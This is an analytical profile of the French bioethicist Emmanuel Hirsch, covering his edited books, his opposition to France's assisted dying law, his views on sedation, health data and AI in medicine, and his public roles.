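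In *Des espoirs chez les patients diagnostiqués au début*, published in Le Quotidien du médecin, the neurologist Emmanuel Cognat prefers the term "timely" diagnosis. The term is useful because it ties the diagnosis to what a particular patient needs and wants. It therefore supports giving an honest answer to someone who comes with a memory problem, but not testing everyone over 60. France has similarly declined to screen the general population. A drug that reliably delayed the disease in people without symptoms would reopen the question of screening.

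Hirsch introduced a collection on the subject in 2016. His colleagues later developed what they call an "ethics of anticipation", the subject of a chapter by Coutellec, Moser and Weil-Dubuc (2021) in *Towards an Ethics of Anticipation Between Hope and Responsibility*. The ethics of anticipation remains one of the team's four research themes.

### Very large books

Hirsch uses the forum's method in his edited books, gathering people who know a problem from different sides and giving each a chapter. *Éthique, médecine et société* has 108 authors and 896 pages. It was meant to connect theory with concrete cases and to give neglected parts of care as much attention as extreme situations.

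The *Traité de bioéthique* is larger still. Its first three volumes, published by Érès in 2010, have 768, 706 and 680 pages. The first covers principles, the second care and new treatments, and the third disability and vulnerability. A fourth volume, on newer areas of bioethics, followed in 2018. *Alzheimer, éthique et société* (2012), which Hirsch edited with Gzil, has 688 pages and is part of the work of the national space. All these Érès volumes are pocket-sized paperbacks, and in 2014 each of the first three volumes of the *Traité* cost €25.

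Hirsch also coordinated *Pandémie 2020*, a collection on the ethics and politics of Covid-19, near the start of the crisis. Two books came out of the Poléthis symposia. *De nouveaux territoires pour l'éthique de la recherche* (2021) covers new areas of research ethics, and *Sciences et pandémies* (2023) covers what the pandemic meant for science.

Didier Sicard, then president of the CCNE, praised *Éthique, médecine et société* for combining the rigour of a scientific treatise with the depth of a philosophical one, and for taking on dilemmas without naively trying to resolve them. He was hardly an independent reviewer, since he wrote the book's preface and may have helped to found the forum.

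Whether that is a virtue depends on what the reader needs. The 2015 special issue is a small example of the format, with more than forty short pieces in about 35 pages. It puts a neurologist's account of a disease beside pieces on family life, the body and the end of life, a range few single authors could cover credibly. But printing Antoine's defence of "degenerative" doesn't settle whether he is right. A ward team that has to choose between two good arguments will find both in such a book, but often no way of ranking them. The format suits a forum that refuses to prescribe, and both can leave readers without help in making such choices.

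Hirsch helped to found the *Revue française d'éthique appliquée*, a journal of applied ethics, and wrote the editorial for its first issue in 2016. His introduction on early diagnosis appeared in the same issue, according to Cairn, an online platform for French journals. He gives his own verdicts in the books he wrote alone, such as *Une éthique pour temps de crise* (2022).

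## Public positions on the end of life, health data and AI

At an Assemblée nationale hearing on 31 July 2018, the deputy Thibault Bazin told Hirsch that some of his remarks were too allusive to follow, according to the transcript. Hirsch replied that he was at least clear in his articles, and then gave a direct opinion on the end of life.

### Sedation until death

The Claeys-Leonetti law of February 2016 allows some patients with a serious and incurable illness to ask for deep and continuous sedation. Doctors make the patient unconscious until death, treat any pain and stop whatever is prolonging life, including artificial feeding. Patients can ask for this if they are close to death and nothing relieves their suffering, or if they have decided to stop a treatment, knowing that this will soon cause death and probably unbearable suffering. Doctors can also use sedation when they withdraw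 life support from someone who can no longer express a wish.

Hirsch told the deputies that deep and continuous sedation was so close to a form of euthanasia that it had made people suspicious and caused difficulties in practice. He blamed a deliberate strategy by the President's office. He said politicians had permitted sedation to avoid euthanasia, which they regarded as the worst outcome. He wanted Parliament either to abolish deep and continuous sedation or to be honest and put the word "euthanasia" in the law, but he did not say which he would choose.

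Defenders of sedation usually argue that the illness, not the doctor, kills the patient. Fabrice Gzil of the Espace éthique made this argument to deputies in April 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur les enjeux éthiques* (2024). He acknowledged some ambiguity between letting someone die and making them die, but said that sedation neither directly nor intentionally hastens a death that is already near.

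This is convincing for a patient with days to live, but less so for one on a ventilator who might have lived for years, because the decision to stop the machine determines when death comes. Even then, the patient is using a right to refuse treatment, and the sedation prevents suffering after the ventilator is stopped. Hirsch was right that the line is blurred, but a lethal injection can end a life that would have continued without any treatment, and sedation is not meant to do that.

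A third option was sedation that was "explicitly lethal". The CESE (2023), a council that advises the government and Parliament on economic and social questions, recalled that it had favoured this in 2018, although its members disagreed on the point. This option would have kept sedation while ending the ambiguity.

### The 2024 bill

In April 2024 a committee of deputies was examining a government bill to let some patients obtain a lethal substance. Of the five speakers at its round table on ethics, only Hirsch argued against the bill, which he described as decriminalising homicide at the patient's request. He also objected to putting palliative care and assisted dying in one text, as if they had the same purpose. He would have preferred Parliament to revise the 1999 law on palliative care separately, and he thought improving care homes was more urgent than either.

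Hirsch mainly worried that the limits in the bill would not last. He reminded the committee that the CCNE's president had called the bill a step towards a later law. Olivier Falorni, the committee's general rapporteur, replied that the president had been thinking several decades ahead.

Two of Hirsch's answers seemed to support wider access to assisted dying. He said that, given the logic of the bill, he did not see how one could refuse people who had always wanted help to die merely because they could no longer speak. He also asked why deputies would accept the word of an adult but not that of a suffering child. These answers make more sense as warnings than as proposals, since every limit looks unfair to the people it excludes once Parliament accepts the principle.

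Véronique Fournier, who founded AP-HP's clinical ethics centre, made the same prediction but drew the opposite conclusion. In Canada, severely disabled patients had successfully challenged in court the rule that death must be foreseeable. She expected the same in France and wanted to drop the rule at once, so that the only remaining condition would be unbearable suffering that nothing relieved. She described a man who could not move his limbs, breathe unaided or feed himself, and whom the bill would not help. In her view, death belongs to each person and not to society, and carers serve their patients rather than their own convictions.

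François Blot, who chairs the ethics committee at the Institut Gustave Roussy, had once been reluctant to legalise assisted dying. He now thought narrow conditions would create pressure for further laws, so he proposed letting more people apply and examining each request very thoroughly. This is a coherent answer to Hirsch's slippery slope argument, but it avoids later expansion by allowing broader access from the start. Both sides expected the limits to loosen but disagreed about whether that would be harmful.

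The disagreement depends partly on how freely people would request assisted dying. The deputy Philippe Juvin said that 58% of requests for euthanasia in Canada came from people on low incomes. That figure means little without knowing what share of seriously ill people are poor. But Valérie Depadt, a lawyer who advises the Espace éthique and did not regard assisted dying as homicide, accepted that poorer people were over-represented and blamed unequal access to good care. Her view supports Hirsch's concern for vulnerable people. His argument about priorities is weaker, because Parliament can improve care homes and legislate on assisted dying in the same year.

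Gzil stood between the two camps. He thought that existing law handled the great majority of cases well and that many requests disappear when patients receive proper care and attention. For the few that remain, he thought a new law would make doctors' responses less arbitrary and protect those who helped. He would have based it on solidarity with the patient rather than on a right to die.

### The collective

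In May 2024 the committee loosened the bill. It dropped the requirement that the illness threaten the patient's life in the short or medium term, and required instead that it be in an "advanced or terminal" phase. It also let patients choose whether to take the substance themselves or have someone else administer it, and created an offence of obstructing assisted dying.

In response, about fifty public figures formed the collective "Démocratie, éthique et solidarités", which Hirsch coordinated, and published a manifesto in Libération on 1 June. The signatories included Claude Évin and Didier Sicard, who had both written prefaces for Hirsch's books, and Jean Leonetti, who gave his name to the 2016 law. Claire Fourcade, president of the palliative care society SFAP, also belonged to the collective. Hirsch had told deputies in 2018 that the SFAP did not have full legitimacy to say what a good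 death was.

Hirsch told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the collective was not in "frontal opposition" to a change in the law and would not have existed without the committee's amendments. This may be true of the collective, some of whose members favoured a controlled change, but it is less true of Hirsch, who had opposed the bill in April and told the newspaper that its vague wording was bound to lead to such extensions. He did accept that an exception to the ban on killing could be justified in particular circumstances. The collective suggested that magistrates take part in the decision.

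The bill lapsed when President Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale that June. Falorni introduced a new one in 2025, and the collective answered it on 3 April with a long opinion. In the Barreau de Paris' summary, *Avis du CDES du 3 avril 2025* (2025), the collective argues that a right to die would expose old, ill and poor people to pressure from their families and society. It criticises the short deadlines and the lack of any outside check before the act, and calls for massive investment in palliative care and suicide prevention.

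The collective also describes existing law as protective and counts deep and continuous sedation among the protections. Seven years earlier, Hirsch had wanted Parliament either to abolish this sedation or to call it euthanasia. He may have changed his mind or accepted a compromise with allies such as Leonetti. Either way, the change weakens his case, because if sedation was euthanasia under another name, France had already crossed the line that the collective was defending.

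Hirsch developed the opinion in *Fin de la vie. Les devoirs d'une démocratie* ("The End of Life: The Duties of a Democracy"), published in May 2025. The same month, he published *Anatomie de la bienveillance*, a book on kindness. Université Paris-Saclay presents it as a continuation of his work on shared responsibility that again closely links theory and practice.

### The law in late 2026

Falorni's assisted dying bill, which Hirsch opposed, became law on 18 August 2026. *Aide à mourir* (Walter, 2026) reports that the deputies passed it at first reading in May 2025 by 305 votes to 199. Walter is vice-president of an association that campaigns for assisted dying. The deputies adopted the final text on 15 July 2026, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it on 14 August.

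An adult who meets five conditions can now claim a right to use a lethal substance. Patients must normally take it themselves, but a doctor or nurse may administer it to those who are physically unable to, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026). The Conseil constitutionnel added three reservations about how to interpret the law. One is that nobody can force a pharmacist to prepare or supply the substance, according to SFAP's *« Aide à mourir »* (2026). SFAP regretted that its other objections had failed.

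No one can use the new right yet, because the government still has to prepare for it. The jurist Martine Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, expects this to happen in 2027. In *Aide à mourir*, Marques (2026) reports an insurer's survey in which doctors and nurses were already worried about pressure from families, the emotional burden and possible lawsuits.

Hirsch did get the separate law on palliative care that he had asked for. Parliament passed it almost unanimously, and it dates from 26 May 2026. But he had wanted separate laws because he considered palliative care and assisted dying different in kind, whereas Lombard describes the laws as complementary. A doctor who receives a request for assisted dying must tell the patient about palliative care and make sure it is available if the patient wants it. Lombard therefore thinks that people who fear assisted dying will replace palliative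 care have partly misunderstood how the laws fit together.

Her own evidence gives them some reason to worry. France has had a law guaranteeing access to palliative care since 1999. Yet in 2023 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found a serious shortage of it in care homes, where a quarter of the French people who die spend their last days. It calculated that, at the current pace, giving every general practitioner further training in palliative care would take more than a century. Doctors can't arrange palliative care where there is no team to provide it. This supports the collective's demand for investment, though it does not show that assisted dying is wrong.

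### What patients owe to research

At the 2018 hearing, the deputy Caroline Janvier asked Hirsch how to balance privacy and innovation in the use of health data. Researchers at an event organised by AP-HP had needed American data for an algorithm to predict septic shock because they could not get enough from French hospitals.

Hirsch questioned in what sense we own our medical data. He said he had benefited from research on other people and wondered what value would entitle him to refuse to show others the same solidarity. He compared this with organ donation. Some participants in that year's public debates had argued that people who refuse to donate organs should not expect to receive one. He did not endorse that rule, but he thought the idea of reciprocity was worth exploring.

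Patients benefit from earlier research, but unevenly. Hirsch noted that even the large American databases were biased from the start. People who are poorly represented in the data will probably gain less from the results, and the bias gets worse if they also refuse to contribute their data.

It is less clear that the benefit creates a duty to hand over data. Patients already support research through taxes and health insurance contributions. If they owe anything more, they owe it to other patients, and a company that sells what it learns from their records is not obviously entitled to it. The comparison with organs is also imperfect, because disclosing a diagnosis can harm a living person, while someone who donates organs after death has little left to lose.

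Hirsch acknowledged that insurers might use data to discriminate. This is the best objection to his argument, since people can reasonably refuse to contribute their data if doing so could prevent them from getting a mortgage. The duty he describes therefore depends on protecting contributors from such discrimination.

Yet he also told Janvier that, given hacking, new technology and deregulation, the battle to keep certain data confidential was "already lost" and people should not be obsessed with it. He may have been right about hacking, but if data are bound to leak, contributing them is riskier, which weakens the duty to do so. The law can still control what people do with information after it has leaked. French insurers, for example, may not take genetic test results into account when they offer cover against death or disability, even if the customer volunteers them.

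Hirsch was more interested in what researchers should do when they find something in anonymised records that could help a patient. If they can trace the patient, should they do so even if the patient never knew about the study? He left this open. His argument about reciprocity suggests that they should, since a patient who contributes to research has some claim on its results. But when discussing brain scans, he also worried about knowledge that nobody can act on. The answer is probably different for a treatable tumour than for an untreatable dementia.

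### Artificial intelligence and the doctor

Hirsch told the same deputies, without giving an example, that artificial intelligence strips doctors of their authority, knowledge, skills and capacity to decide. His claim resembles a passage he quoted from a December 2017 CNIL report, about how algorithms weaken traditional figures of authority. He admired the report's title, a question about how humans can keep the upper hand.

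He was even more enthusiastic about Cédric Villani's report on artificial intelligence, which he called his main point of reference at the time. He liked its aim of giving AI a meaning and its proposal to assess the social effects of research before it begins. He thought bioethics should copy this approach and move from consulting citizens to letting them evaluate.

Whether doctors' loss of authority is bad depends on who gains it. Hirsch had long argued that doctors should share decisions with patients, and people with AIDS had already taken some of that authority from them. A program that helps a patient question a diagnosis continues this change, but one that only its manufacturer understands may move the decision to a company, which is harder to question than a doctor. Hirsch seems to have feared the second outcome more, since he complained that start-ups were deciding the future of society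 by criteria whose social value nobody had assessed.

Hirsch welcomed AI that could take over thankless tasks in care homes or help someone with a neurodegenerative disease stay at home for longer, which he called a gain in freedom. This is plausible, but a device that lets people live at home may also keep them under surveillance. One example is the electronic bracelets that the health ministry had wanted the national neurodegenerative space to debate.

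Hirsch later worked on these questions in official roles. Université Paris-Saclay describes him as vice-president of the national institute of e-health and a member of "the operational ethics committee". The committee's name is probably a loose translation of Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), the national pilot committee on digital ethics. The university does not attribute any particular opinion or report to him in either role, so his influence is hard to judge.

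### Taking sides

Hirsch has been head of ethics since 2023 at Emeis, formerly Orpea, which runs care homes, rehabilitation clinics and psychiatric units. He also chairs the ethics council of the Rafaël Institute and sits on a committee of the Alzheimer's Foundation. The university says he also takes part in discussions at the national academies of medicine and surgery, though he may not be a member of either.

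In the same 2025 portrait, he accepts the label "ethical activism" for his career. In 2018 he told the deputies that ethics spaces had "no legitimacy" to pronounce on questions such as the end of life. He said their job was to identify problems, bring people together and pass on knowledge, without replacing those with the authority to decide. He also said he felt uncomfortable giving his own convictions as a professor of ethics or the head of a forum.

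One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish Hirsch's own views from those of the Espace éthique. He left it in 2022 and formed the collective two years later as a private citizen with the title of professor. The Espace éthique did not adopt his position, and Gzil and Depadt, who both had posts there, disagreed with him in front of the deputies in 2024.

But the separation was never complete. Hirsch was still the director when he called sedation a form of euthanasia at a hearing, where he also said that nobody can do ethics without being involved and taking risks. He thought it was not enough to issue an opinion from a distance, and had recently asked the head of a national ethics body whether any of its members had gone to Reims to meet the family of Vincent Lambert, a severely brain-damaged man whose relatives were fighting in court over whether doctors should stop feeding him.

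Hirsch ended the hearing by telling the deputies that responsible, democratic ethics should go beyond debate and support the choices of Parliament and the government. By that standard, he should now help carers apply a law even though he campaigned against it.
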